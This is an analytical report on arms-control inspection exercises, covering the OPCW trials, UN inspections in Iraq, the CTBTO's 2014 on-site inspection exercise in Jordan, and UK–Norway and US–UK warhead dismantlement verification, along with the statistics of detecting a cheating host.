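Exercises are much better at revealing weaknesses than at proving that a system works. If a sample gets stuck for 15 months in a country that volunteered to help, inspectors should expect at least as much trouble in a country that doesn't want them. But a friendly host letting the team in on time reveals very little about what a guilty one would do, because hosts in exercises have agreed to take part and usually want the event to go well.

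Some of this depends on how the exercise is designed. Organisers can tell the host to stall, send staff home or lose the keys, as in the 2002 tabletop exercise. They can also include a hidden violation, but the OPCW's list does not record whether any of its exercises did, and the early British and West German trials had none.

It would take many exercises with planted violations to measure how often inspectors would catch a cheat. Suppose organisers had hidden a violation in all nine of the exercises held at a site, and inspectors had found it every time. With 95 per cent confidence, the lowest success rate consistent with that result is:

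lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of successes in a row)

Nine successes in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that inspectors find hidden violations at least about 72 per cent of the time. Showing a rate of at least 90 per cent would take 29 in a row. Some exercises should also have nothing hidden, without the inspectors knowing which ones, because otherwise they could get a perfect score by accusing every host.

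A government's determination to keep inspectors out is harder to rehearse. United Nations inspectors met it repeatedly in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In June 1991 Iraq kept nuclear inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib for three days. When they got in on 26 June, the equipment they had come to see was gone. Two days later they found it on trucks at another site, near Fallujah. The trucks were carrying parts of machines for enriching uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as the inspectors tried to photograph them.

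In September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad found documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and refused to hand them back. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days. In July 1992 Iraq refused to let inspectors into its agriculture ministry, where they expected to find weapons records. The inspectors watched the building from outside for 17 days, then left because of threats to their safety. Another team entered at the end of the month and found none.

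A host in an exercise could act out most of these tactics, though not the real danger. The three-day delay at Abu Ghraib would have been legal under the chemical weapons treaty, which makes it a good test case. The organisers could let the host remove equipment during the permitted wait and see whether the inspectors noticed.

An exercise cannot show what other governments would do if the host refused to give way. Iraq had lost a war and accepted inspections as part of the ceasefire, and the UN Security Council could threaten it with force. It still blocked inspectors for days or weeks at a time, and released the team in the car park only under pressure from the Council. OPCW inspectors would have much less power behind them, and governments on the Executive Council would have to decide whether a refusal was worth a confrontation.

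## What did the 2014 test-ban exercise in Jordan show?

In November 2014, the CTBTO ran an exercise in Jordan with a planted violation, which the early British and West German trials did not have. Forty inspectors searched about 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea for signs of an underground nuclear explosion, while another team played a government that denied any violation. The inspectors found the right place. How far this result applies to a real case depends on how the organisers built the scenario and how hard the team playing the government tried to stop the inspectors.

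### From a signal to a vote

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth and may leak radioactive gas through cracks in the rock. The CTBTO monitors for both with a network that will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. Once the treaty is in force, any member that finds the data suspicious can request an inspection.

The treaty text published by the CTBTO requires a request to rest on data from this network, technical information a government has lawfully gathered itself, or both. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also requires the estimated place and time of the event, with margins of error. A chemical weapons request needs only a "concern", so a test-ban accuser has to show more evidence at the start. But much of that evidence is likely to come from the shared network, so presenting it poses less risk to secret sources.

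The accused state learns of the request within six hours and has 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours. The accuser and the accused may join the Council's debate but not vote. An inspection needs 30 votes from the Council's 51 members, according to *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015). Mackby was a technical observer at the Jordan exercise and had earlier been secretary of the treaty negotiations.

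The difference from the OPCW's vote to stop an inspection matters most when members abstain or stay away. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the test-ban Council, 49 members can vote, and 20 absences are enough to prevent an inspection. In the same situation at the OPCW, nine absences guarantee that the inspection goes ahead.

The stricter rule can be defended because a test-ban inspection can cover an area larger than Berlin and last for months, and the Council has technical data to judge. But the vote lets governments protect an ally even when the data are strong. Once an inspection has begun, the treaty makes it harder to stop.

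| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start the inspection | Needs 30 votes in favour |
| Continue after the first progress report | Goes ahead unless 26 members vote to stop |
| Drill | Needs 26 votes in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | Needs 26 votes in favour |
| End early because the inspectors recommend it | Goes ahead unless 34 members object |

Under Article IV of the treaty, the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the Council receiving the request, though Mackby counts the six days from the vote. If the Council takes its full 96 hours to decide, only two days remain, so the CTBTO has to start preparing before it knows the result. After the team lands, the host has 36 hours to bring it to the inspection area, and work there must begin within 72 hours of landing.

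A violator can therefore have almost nine days' warning, compared with about five under the chemical treaty. It can use that time to plough over tracks or remove cables, but it cannot move a cavity deep in the rock. The delay does more harm to the inspectors' best evidence, the radioactive gases, which disappear even if the violator does nothing.

### What a host may close off

The host can declare parts of the inspection area to be restricted-access sites. Each can cover up to four square kilometres, and together they can cover up to 50 square kilometres, which is 5 per cent of the largest permitted inspection area. The sites must be at least 20 metres apart, so the host cannot join several into one large closed zone.

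Inspectors can put equipment right up to the boundary of a restricted site and look at any open ground inside it. If they show that they need to enter, the treaty says the host must let some of them in for specific tasks, though it may shroud sensitive objects first. But the treaty also gives the host the final decision on access. If the host refuses entry to a square site of four square kilometres, the nearest equipment will be a kilometre from the centre.

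The host does not have to declare these sites on the first day and can wait until inspectors ask to visit a place before closing it. That gives a guilty host some freedom to react, although closing a place with no obvious need for protection, such as an empty quarry, may make inspectors suspicious.

Entering buildings is harder still. Inspectors gain the right to enter only after the inspection has passed its first progress report, due within 25 days of the vote, and only if they can show that they cannot do the work from outside. The host may still restrict the visit or, in exceptional cases, forbid it.

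### An explosion that never happened

The exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 and involved more than 200 experts and about 150 tonnes of equipment. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, put the cost at an estimated $10.3 million, including in-kind contributions. Mackby later reported that the CTBTO had spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries had contributed another $10 million in cash and in kind, so the full cost may have been about twice Kimball's figure.

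In the scenario, the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 tremor in the fictional state of Maridia at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October, and then detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce. Maridia's neighbour Alluvia had also detected the gas, and requested an inspection. Maridia expressed outrage and said that the tremor was an earthquake, which was plausible in a region where three tectonic plates meet, and that the xenon came from a factory making medical isotopes.

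Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the scenario, and several had worked on nuclear tests. Their task force began in November 2012 and considered 150 possible locations. Project manager Gordon MacLeod told Oleson (*On-site inspections*, 2015) that the planners started with what the monitoring network would detect from a real test, then worked backwards to decide what inspectors should find on the ground.

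The organisers set off three chemical explosions to make seismic signals. They also buried pipes and borehole casings for the inspectors to detect (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*). They could not put the gases from a nuclear explosion into the Jordanian ground, so they added radioactive gas to some of the samples before the laboratory analysed them. This tested the laboratory's analysis but not the gas collection, because a sample from a badly placed tube could still have produced a positive result.

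The exercise began after the imaginary Council had voted, so diplomats didn't have to argue over whether Alluvia's evidence was good enough. The organisers also shortened the inspection from a possible 130 days to about 30, and its first phase to ten.

### From 1,000 square kilometres to one quarry

The search area ran from the shore of the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, to mountains over 1,800 metres high. Inspectors worked 12 to 14 hours a day and bargained with herders and landowners. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, so the inspectors lost some of the data.

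The treaty requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods. The inspectors in Jordan first studied satellite images and flew over the whole area by helicopter with handheld cameras, looking for fresh landslides, scraped earth and roads that led nowhere. They also set up 18 seismic stations early on to detect the small aftershocks that occur when the cavity left by an explosion begins to collapse. These aftershocks can help inspectors locate the cavity, but they die away quickly.

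By 20 November, the team had marked 29 areas of interest, which it called polygons, on its maps. It had carried out 137 field missions, 35 of them to look at places on the ground. Within days it had dropped several polygons in the south and was concentrating on two, numbers 18 and 29.

At polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked, grated door in a hillside, with newly laid stones in front. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. With Maridia's permission, they drew air from behind the door through a tube and took it back to their base for analysis. Later they measured gravity at points across the hill above, because gravity is very slightly weaker over a hollow space.

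Polygon 29 was an old quarry. Inspectors saw a pipe sticking out of the ground with wires coming from it, fractured buildings, and freshly ploughed land nearby. Satellite photographs showed that someone had improved the road since September. All of this could have been innocent, but together these signs were a good reason to look for gas in the soil.

To sample air from underground, the team used a geoprobe, a machine on a flatbed lorry that punches holes up to about five metres deep. They ran tubes into the holes, drew air out overnight into a large balloon, and compressed it into a tank to take to the laboratory. The team could analyse only three to five samples a day, so it had to narrow the search before it began sampling.

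| Method | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and overflights | Disturbed ground and changed roads, which helped the team choose its polygons |
| Seismic stations | Four local events, including one explosion and at least one possible aftershock |
| Visits on foot | The locked door at polygon 18, and the pipe and damaged buildings at polygon 29 |
| Gravity measurements | A check for a tunnel behind the door |
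| Radiation measurements and samples | Iodine-131, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, at polygon 29 |
| Soil gas sampling | Xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37 at polygon 29 |

On 6 December, the inspectors and Maridia signed a record of the preliminary findings. Maridia still said the iodine came from a spill during a groundwater study. The argon was also open to dispute, because argon-37 forms when neutrons strike calcium, and limestone contains a lot of calcium. Maridia had much more trouble explaining the xenon in the soil of that particular quarry.

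Gregor Malich, the inspection team's leader, said the team had found radioactive substances "indicative of a nuclear explosion" (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, 2014). Under the treaty, inspectors can report such facts, but only the member states can judge whether somebody broke the ban.

The exercise's most useful result is probably the order of the search. Gas sampling produced the best evidence, but the team could not have covered 1,000 square kilometres at five samples a day. It used photographs and visits to decide where to bring the geoprobe, although these did not prove that a nuclear explosion had taken place. This approach depended on inspectors being free to go almost anywhere, and Maridia did not try very hard to stop them.

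### How Maridia used its rights

Maridia's representatives went on every mission, checked the equipment before it left the base and after it came back, reviewed the data with the inspectors, and received half of every sample. These are ordinary rights under the treaty. They probably made the findings harder for Maridia to dispute, since it could test the same material itself.

The first serious quarrel began when an inspector at polygon 18 was wiping a pipe for traces of radioactive material and its cap fell off in his hand. He was supposed to ask before wiping anything. Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation, threatened to bar the team from the site if it happened again, and suggested that the inspector might have to leave. The inspector explained that the hinge was broken, and the team kept working at polygon 18.

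The quarrel came the day before the inspectors wanted to bring in the geoprobes. The representative said permission for such heavy equipment usually took three weeks, and Maridia held it up for a few days, until 26 November. When the team asked to visit another place, he said the landowners objected and he would have to consult them.

Soon after Maridia noticed the inspectors' interest in polygon 29, it also declared a restricted-access site there, citing security risks. The inspectors could still see the pipe and the damaged buildings. They later took gas samples at the polygon, although Mackby does not make clear whether they took them inside the restricted site or at its edge. Either way, they got the most important evidence despite the restriction.

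A delay of a few days was a large part of the second phase, which lasted only from 22 November to 4 December. In a real inspection that could run for 130 days, the lost working time would matter less, but the loss of gas would matter more. Half of any xenon-133 decays every 5.24 days, and half of any argon-37 every 35 days, so:

share of the gas left = 0.5^(days since the explosion ÷ half-life in days)

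If a nuclear explosion had really taken place on 28 October, these shares of the original gas would have remained, ignoring any that leaked away:

| Date | Days since the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, first field phase begins | 14 | 16% | 76% |
| 26 November, geoprobes arrive | 29 | 2% | 56% |
| 2 December, team has several xenon detections | 35 | 1% | 50% |

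If a host delays inspectors for three days by asking for permits, about a third of the remaining xenon decays. Only about 6 per cent of the argon decays in that time, which is one reason for the CTBTO to have a portable argon laboratory, the only one in the world at the time. The stalling in Jordan had no such effect, because the organisers controlled how much gas was in the samples.

Maridia was a fairly mild opponent. It had only about 25 people, fewer than a real host would use, and many of them did several jobs. Its players were close colleagues of the inspectors. One of them, Charles Carrigan, worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had developed the inspectors' soil gas system. He regretted that the inspectors had so little time to use all their technologies. Nobody seems to have rehearsed a host that closed all 50 square kilometres it was entitled to close, or one that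 refused to let inspectors into a restricted site after they had shown a need to enter.

### What went wrong

The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, said after the exercise that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organisation. John Walker, who led the evaluation team and was apparently the British official who had worked on the chemical weapons trials, said more cautiously that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on earlier ones.

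Walker's experience makes his opinion worth having, but he was an insider. In the same statement he referred to the earlier exercises as ones "that we've run". His view was also preliminary, given before the 2015 workshops where participants and outside evaluators were due to review the results.

Other experts also thought well of the exercise overall, but gave Mackby a more detailed list of faults. Some inspectors had missed obvious signs. The team underestimated how long it would take to reach some sites, and did not study its data closely enough to rule out places that were unsuitable for a nuclear test. The team also took longer than expected to find the iodine at polygon 29, and should have taken more samples.

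Some of the equipment failed too, including a high-resolution camera on the first overflight and several radiation detectors. Other faults delayed later flights. The experts thought staff should have run the equipment more often while it was stored in Vienna. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, said the team needed to upload and process its data faster.

The aftershock network was less dependable than earlier tests had suggested. CTBTO staff had tested and improved it on easier ground in Austria and Hungary. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection* (2015) reports that the steep ground by the Dead Sea caused "considerable limitations" that those tests had not led staff to expect. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues also found in that paper that inspectors need precise records of the stations to locate a tremor accurately.

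These faults are believable because the people reporting them had good reason to want the exercise to look good. The success is harder to interpret. The inspectors did not know the scenario, but they could reasonably assume there was something to find, since 150 tonnes of equipment had been shipped to Jordan for the exercise. A control team also stepped in when necessary to keep the inspection within the scenario. In late November, the head of the scenario task force, Ward Hawkins, said that the inspectors were more or less where they should be.

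The scenario was also easier than some real cases would be. If the rock holds in all the gas from an explosion, which Mackby says would be unusual, inspectors might find no radioactive evidence near the surface. They could then ask the Council for permission to drill. The team in Jordan used every permitted technique except drilling and resonance seismometry, a way of searching for underground cavities.

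Even if the inspectors had had no help, one success in one attempt would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for the OPCW's exercises. The exercise showed that the method can work, but Zerbo was much more confident than this result justified.

### From Kazakhstan to Namibia

The CTBTO had held an earlier exercise in 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. The inspectors tried ten techniques, and the evaluation identified where the organisation needed more work. The United States, which has a great deal of experience with nuclear testing, did not take part. Some participants found the 2008 scenario less plausible than the one in Jordan.

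From 2009, the CTBTO practised separate parts of an inspection in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan. According to Kimball, its staff tested infrared and other special sensors for overflights, and checked that a host could not listen in on the inspectors' communications. Walker counted three build-up exercises in the two years before the 2014 exercise in Jordan. Practising the parts separately let staff improve one system without the cost of flying everyone to a desert.

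By 2014 the CTBTO had a better operations centre in Vienna, improved field communications and a faster way to move equipment, according to its *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*. Staff packed instruments and generators into airfreight containers so that inspectors could use them without unloading them. Barcodes on all 431 pieces of equipment sped up the checks. The United States took part fully this time, and the team used five more techniques than in Kazakhstan.

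The smaller exercises could not show how all these parts would work together in difficult terrain, as the trouble with the aftershock network made clear. But they let the organisers find faults in Austria that could otherwise have taken up part of an expensive month in Jordan. A staged programme for AI inspections could follow the same principle.

The next full exercise took much longer to arrange, leaving a gap of almost twelve years. The CTBTO first chose Sri Lanka to host it in 2025 (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but in November 2025 it confirmed Namibia for 2026 instead (CTBTO, 2025). The CTBTO calls up inspectors from a list of trained people and has no permanent inspectors, so many of those who learned from Jordan may no longer be available.

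Hartman reported that teams in Namibia had begun their search by 16 October, and they were still working when Kommersant published its interview with Robert Floyd on 16 November. Experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. Xinhua reported that external evaluators were also present, but no findings were public by the end of November 2026.

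## What did the UK–Norway exercises show about checking a warhead no one may see?

A state that has promised to dismantle a nuclear warhead cannot simply let foreign inspectors watch the work. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the nuclear powers it recognises from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, and bars those other states from accepting help. If inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons learned how to build a warhead, both governments could be breaking the treaty. The warhead's owner would also refuse to let inspectors watch for the sake of its own security. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that workers took a real warhead apart, even though they are allowed to see only a closed container for most of the process.

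Britain and Norway began working together on this problem in 2007 and held exercises in 2008, 2009 and 2010. In the fictional scenario, the host had invited the inspectors and faced no accusation, but it used many of the measures that Britain had tried in its practice inspections for the chemical weapons treaty. The two governments described their early work in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). VERTIC, a London verification organisation, observed the first two exercises and published a separate account by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. VERTIC advised the project and both governments were among its funders, but its account is franker about the quarrels than the governments' paper.

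### Torland invites Luvania

In both early exercises, held in Norway, Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Swapping roles let each side see the problem from the other's position. It also meant that Norway invented the secrets, so British weapons experts did not have to guard real ones in front of foreigners.

Torland had ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to verify that it was dismantling one. The organisers built a mock bomb containing cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium. The job would be complete when the bomb's pit, its core of nuclear material, was in a monitored store.

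In December 2008 the British made a familiarisation visit to learn the layout and negotiate the rules for the later inspection. *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) describes a dry run the month before as indispensable. The British arrived with a clear plan to trace the bomb's route and find the points where someone could divert material. The Norwegians agreed to requests only "in principle" and referred matters to higher authority. This was partly a bargaining tactic, but it also had a security purpose, because several harmless facts can add up to a secret. A host may therefore want to see all the requests before finally granting any.

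In one dispute, Luvania wanted to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that a radiation reading on the bomb itself would be stronger evidence than one on a closed box. Torland suspected a ploy and refused. The British, who played Luvania, later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing.

The two teams' written agreement left out so much detail that the planners had to hold another meeting outside the game. The planners gave the players the results as invented minutes, but many of the British players never read them. When the inspectors returned in June 2009, the teams still had to negotiate over floor plans, photographs, serial numbers and the surfaces that seals could stick to.

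### Following one bomb through a building

The June inspection depended on an unbroken chain of custody. Torland's workers took the bomb apart over several days. The inspectors could not watch the sensitive stages, so they checked what went into the work area and what came out.

The inspectors first swept the empty area with gamma and neutron detectors to make sure it held no hidden radioactive material, and sealed the openings they could. The bomb then arrived in a sealed container, and a device called an information barrier confirmed that the container held the declared material. Workers took the bomb apart in private. When containers came out, the barrier had to confirm the material in the one declared to hold the pit, and ordinary detectors had to find nothing radioactive in the others. Finally, the inspectors swept the area again. If the material was in the declared container and nowhere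 else, nobody had diverted it.

The host, Torland, had its own controls. Inspectors gave up their phones and watches, went through a metal detector and notionally changed into clothes that Torland supplied. They wrote on numbered notepads, which Torland collected and read before releasing the notes. Torland banned tissues, although several inspectors had severe colds, because inspectors could use them to pick up traces of material for laboratory analysis. The inspectors had a room in a low-security area where they could use their own computers, which both sides considered very important.

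The chain had weak points, which the governments described in some detail.

| Measure | What it was meant to show | Weakness in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation sweeps | No hidden material in the area before or after the work | Very slow, and covered tools could have hidden a shielded container |
| Seals on containers and rooms | Nobody had opened them | Some peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal |
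| Cameras | Nobody had used a closed door or come through a ceiling | The players only pretended to have them |
| Information barrier | The container held the declared material | It could not show that the object was a bomb |
| Weapon documents | The serial numbers and dimensions matched an Odin | A host could forge them |

Torland supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell whether someone had swapped one. They covered each seal with glue containing glitter, which set in a random pattern, and photographed it. Later they photographed it again and switched between the two images on a computer so that any change would stand out. The method worked well but took a long time because there were so many seals, and the teams disagreed about how far to rely on the human eye.

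During the inspection, a Norwegian employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed the seals. Notional camera footage then "proved" that the employee had done it. Cliff and colleagues present this as a success for the cameras, because they gave the inspectors a second line of defence. But no footage existed, so the organisers in effect gave the inspectors the explanation. The incident shows that a disturbed seal can have an innocent cause, which is a good argument for a second check, but not that a real camera would have been pointing at that door.

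### How good was the result?

The inspectors reported with a "high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the whole dismantlement process. They called Torland's cooperation exemplary, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets.

VERTIC's account casts doubt on both conclusions. Under the agreement, Torland's staff were to take every measurement while the inspectors watched. The governments admit that the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. According to Cliff and colleagues, a misunderstanding let the inspectors take all the measurements themselves, and Torland lost control of a major part of the process. Torland's satisfaction is also weak evidence about a real weapons plant, because the Norwegian players knew no real warhead secrets and protected whatever they thought a nuclear power would protect.

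The two sides also argued more than the word "exemplary" suggests. The Norwegians accused the British of asking for more access just to see how far they could go. Torland's policy was to grant access unless it found a security reason not to. Its own head of security bitterly opposed this and wanted the inspectors to justify each request. Torland became firmer as the inspectors asked for things outside the original agreement.

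Neither team had instructions to cheat. The governments noticed several moments when Torland could have removed material or staged a deception, but they doubted that a host would risk it, because the host could not have predicted them. This gives some reassurance about improvised cheating, but less about a host that has months to prepare the building.

Cliff and colleagues compare this with Field Test 34, an American exercise of 1967 in which the host did cheat, for instance by altering equipment to give false readings. They put the detection rate at only 4 per cent. They point out that a host that cheated 20 times would still have a 56 per cent chance of being caught at least once:

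chance of catching at least one act = 1 − 0.96^20 = 56%

This assumes that every act carries the same independent risk. It also offers little reassurance when inspectors are following a single warhead, because one successful swap would be enough to deceive them.

### A box that shows only red or green

Of all the parts of the project, the information barrier dealt most directly with secrecy. Its germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming through the container wall. Each radioactive isotope, or variant of an element, gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a full reading can reveal a lot about what is inside. The detector passed the reading to an electronic unit, where software compared it with the declared material. The unit showed a green light if enough of the material was present and a red light if not, then deleted the data.

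The two countries designed the barrier together, and each built a prototype. Both prototypes passed an agreed set of tests before the exercise and worked during it. The inspectors used the system four times and correctly got a green light each time. This is encouraging, but nobody cheated, so the exercise did not test whether the barrier would expose a false declaration in the field.

Detecting cobalt is also easier than checking weapons plutonium. The later version, described in Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), compares two plutonium isotopes:

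isotope ratio = amount of plutonium-239 ÷ amount of plutonium-240

The barrier shows a pass if the ratio is above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10, plutonium with 94 parts of the first isotope to 6 of the second would pass, because its ratio is about 16. Plutonium with 70 parts to 30 would fail, because its ratio is about 2.3. Inspectors learn whether the ratio is above the threshold, but not the plutonium's exact composition, which a host may regard as secret.

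In autumn 2012 the developers tested the barrier at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on real plutonium samples of hundreds of grams. They improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The governments still called it a research tool and were working out how to interpret its result when nobody outside the host state knows what is in the container.

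### Who could have rigged it?

A simple light is useful only if both sides trust the device that controls it. The host worries that the device might secretly store the full reading, which the inspectors would then take home. The inspectors worry that the host has altered the device to show green no matter what is in the box. Each side therefore wants to examine the device, but the more freely one side can handle it, the more reason the other has to suspect tampering.

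Britain and Norway tried to reduce the problem by designing the barrier jointly and keeping it simple. They used standard commercial parts that either side could inspect, and the host could swap a module if the inspectors asked to take one away for checking. They also wrote two versions of the software to see which was easier to check. One used a high-level programming language, which people can read fairly easily but another program must translate into instructions for the chip. The other used assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to those instructions.

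Two gaps remained. First, after a measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the one that processed the data and decided which light came on, because it had handled the secret reading. The second gap was between the detector and the barrier. The detector always records everything, and Cliff and colleagues warned that someone could copy or change that information before it reached the software.

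To guard against tampering, the host would make several identical units. The inspectors would choose some at random to take away and examine, while the rest stayed under seal for use at the site. The inspectors could take apart the units they removed, and the host could be sure that no unit used to measure a warhead would leave the country.

The protection this gives can be worked out. Suppose the host makes N units and rigs r of them. The inspectors randomly choose one to use and k others to examine, and always recognise a rigged unit when they examine it. The host succeeds only if the unit in use is rigged and all the examined units are clean:

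chance of success = (r / N) × C(N − r, k) / C(N − 1, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b units from a. The table shows the results when the inspectors examine five of ten units.

| Units the host rigs (of 10) | Host gets a rigged unit into use undetected | Inspectors find a rigged unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |

Rigging more units does not help the host, because it makes exposure more likely. But random selection does not protect the inspectors if they cannot recognise the alteration, or if someone swaps the chosen unit before they use it. Britain and Norway tried random selection on seals in their third exercise and lost sight of the ones they had chosen.

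### An unhelpful host

The third exercise took place in December 2010 at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. The Norwegian buildings had not been high-security sites, and the organisers wanted to see how real security and safety rules would affect an inspection. Britain now played Torland. Its team had instructions to put security first, act as if it had no experience of inspections and offer nothing unless asked. The Norwegian team had experience as inspectors for the OPCW or in national nuclear safeguards, or as hosts in the earlier exercises.

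The teams negotiated on the first day, visited a mock storage building on the second and reviewed the exercise on the third. According to the official report, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative*, the Norwegians expected to see every relevant area and receive floor plans. They also wanted to confirm the site's position by satellite navigation, measure the background radiation and see all ten bombs. Torland would not release maps of the site or details of how it built its containers, because both were part of its physical security. It feared that background radiation measurements might reveal what else went on in the building.

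Explosives and radiation safety rules gave Torland a reason to admit only four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. It offered two visits so that everyone could go in. The official report acknowledges that Torland also wanted small, short visits because they were easier to control. An inspector would have found it hard to tell the two motives apart, since the safety rules were real.

The 75 minutes gave the inspectors less working time than they had expected. They had understood "the facility" to mean the room with the container in it, but Torland meant the whole building, including the area where visitors had to change into protective clothing. Changing took up a large part of the visit. Splitting the team between buildings also made it harder for the inspectors to coordinate.

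The inspectors randomly chose two sets of seals from a batch that had never been in the high-security area. They took one set away and tested it to destruction. Torland carried the other set in a clear plastic bag so that the inspectors could keep it in view. But both sides lost sight of that set at times before the seals were applied, and one such moment would have been enough for a host to substitute its own seals.

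The Norwegians formally completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They could not move around enough to find possible routes for removing material, and they could not judge whether a seal on the container was effective without knowing how the container was made. A building designed for inspected dismantlement would avoid some of these problems, because inspectors could check it against an agreed plan before work began. Participants at a 2011 workshop in London thought such a building might cost too much.

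The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative host can make inspectors more confident. This seems likely, but the comparison with 2009 does not isolate the effect of cooperation. The country playing the inspectors, the site, the tasks and the length of the visit had also changed, and the planners had expected the inspectors to be dissatisfied. The exercise is better evidence that vague language can cause disputes. The dispute over "the facility" could have arisen without bad faith, and a definition in the agreement would have prevented it.

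By 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom had come to think that visits without agreed procedures were unlikely to be of much use, because a cautious host would impose heavy restrictions. Inspectors should not have to negotiate much on the day. This is a serious warning for challenge inspections, which may take place at sites that nobody has prepared. Governments can still agree in advance on definitions, equipment and rules for seals, even if they cannot know which building an inspector will want to enter.

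### Two allies quarrel over equipment

In 2010 and 2011, Britain carried out a more realistic exercise with the United States. The Americans, playing Tachonia, verified the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to the British, who played Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two sides negotiated for about 18 months before the final visit in November 2011.

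According to a joint report published by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, the exercise took place in a working nuclear facility at Burghfield in England, using a mock-up with real nuclear material and simulated explosives. Because a 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States share classified weapons information, a faulty instrument could reveal a secret without causing a security breach. The two countries could therefore try methods that Britain could not have risked with Norway.

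The teams improved on the Norwegian chain of custody by building a "room within a room" around the dismantlement work. Its panels would show signs of tampering, and cameras, seals and radiation detectors covered the boundary. Inspectors could therefore rely less on seals attached to the host's painted walls.

The exercise exposed a conflict between two equipment checks that the National Nuclear Security Administration distinguishes: certification, the host's check that a device is safe to use near a warhead, and authentication, the inspectors' check that the device is genuine. The inspectors did not expect to have to explain why they were testing or rejecting a device. The host thought it had an equal right to take part, because a badly handled test could lead to a false finding that it had broken the treaty.

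The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell as saying that the inspectors found the host's questions "intrusive and controlling". The inspectors rebuffed the host, who then doubted that they sincerely wanted to cooperate. Both reactions were reasonable, given what each side expected. Hauck worked at an American weapons laboratory and Russell at AWE, so the criticism comes from inside both governments' programmes. If close allies with a legal right to share secrets could fall out this way, rival states probably would too, unless they agreed beforehand who may test what.

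### When trust looks like evidence

Earlier British–American exercises show that such mistrust can also fade. At Burghfield in 2002, minor issues grew into disagreements, but the teams gradually began to talk constructively and compromise. The hosts let carefully briefed staff answer questions in their own words, and the staff revealed no secrets despite some searching questions. Scripted answers also protect secrets, but they can make honest hosts seem to be acting. In 2006, staff at the Pantex warhead plant in Texas read out prepared answers, and the visitors wondered whether they were talking to real employees. The visitors became more confident only as the hosts told them more.

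Britain and Norway also found that participants became friendlier as the work went on. This helps with negotiation but makes the inspectors' final judgement harder to interpret. Researchers at King's College London use "trust" to mean a belief that the other side has good intentions, and "confidence" to mean a judgement based on evidence. An inspector can have one without the other. For example, two governments may trust each other completely and still have no way to detect a swapped warhead.

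The distinction raises doubts about the 2009 result. Cliff and colleagues thought the evidence could support only "some confidence" that Torland had dismantled a warhead, and that the host's openness had contributed to the inspectors' "high confidence". A host that was cheating could have been just as open. The inspectors also felt growing pressure to deliver what the two states had agreed, because other countries would scrutinise their conclusions, and that pressure may have made a favourable report more attractive.

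King's College then worked with the two countries on student exercises to study trust. Reistad's *Disarmament Verification* counts eight held in Norway since the series began in 2013. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) draws on six of them, with participants from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The organisers controlled what technical information the students received and how the hosts treated them, and used questionnaires, interviews and feedback during play to track how the students' assessments changed.

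This design separates a host's manner from the evidence it provides better than the government exercises did. But the results are qualitative, and students have no careers or real weapons to protect. Allen and colleagues thought the need for secrecy would probably make complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to reach.

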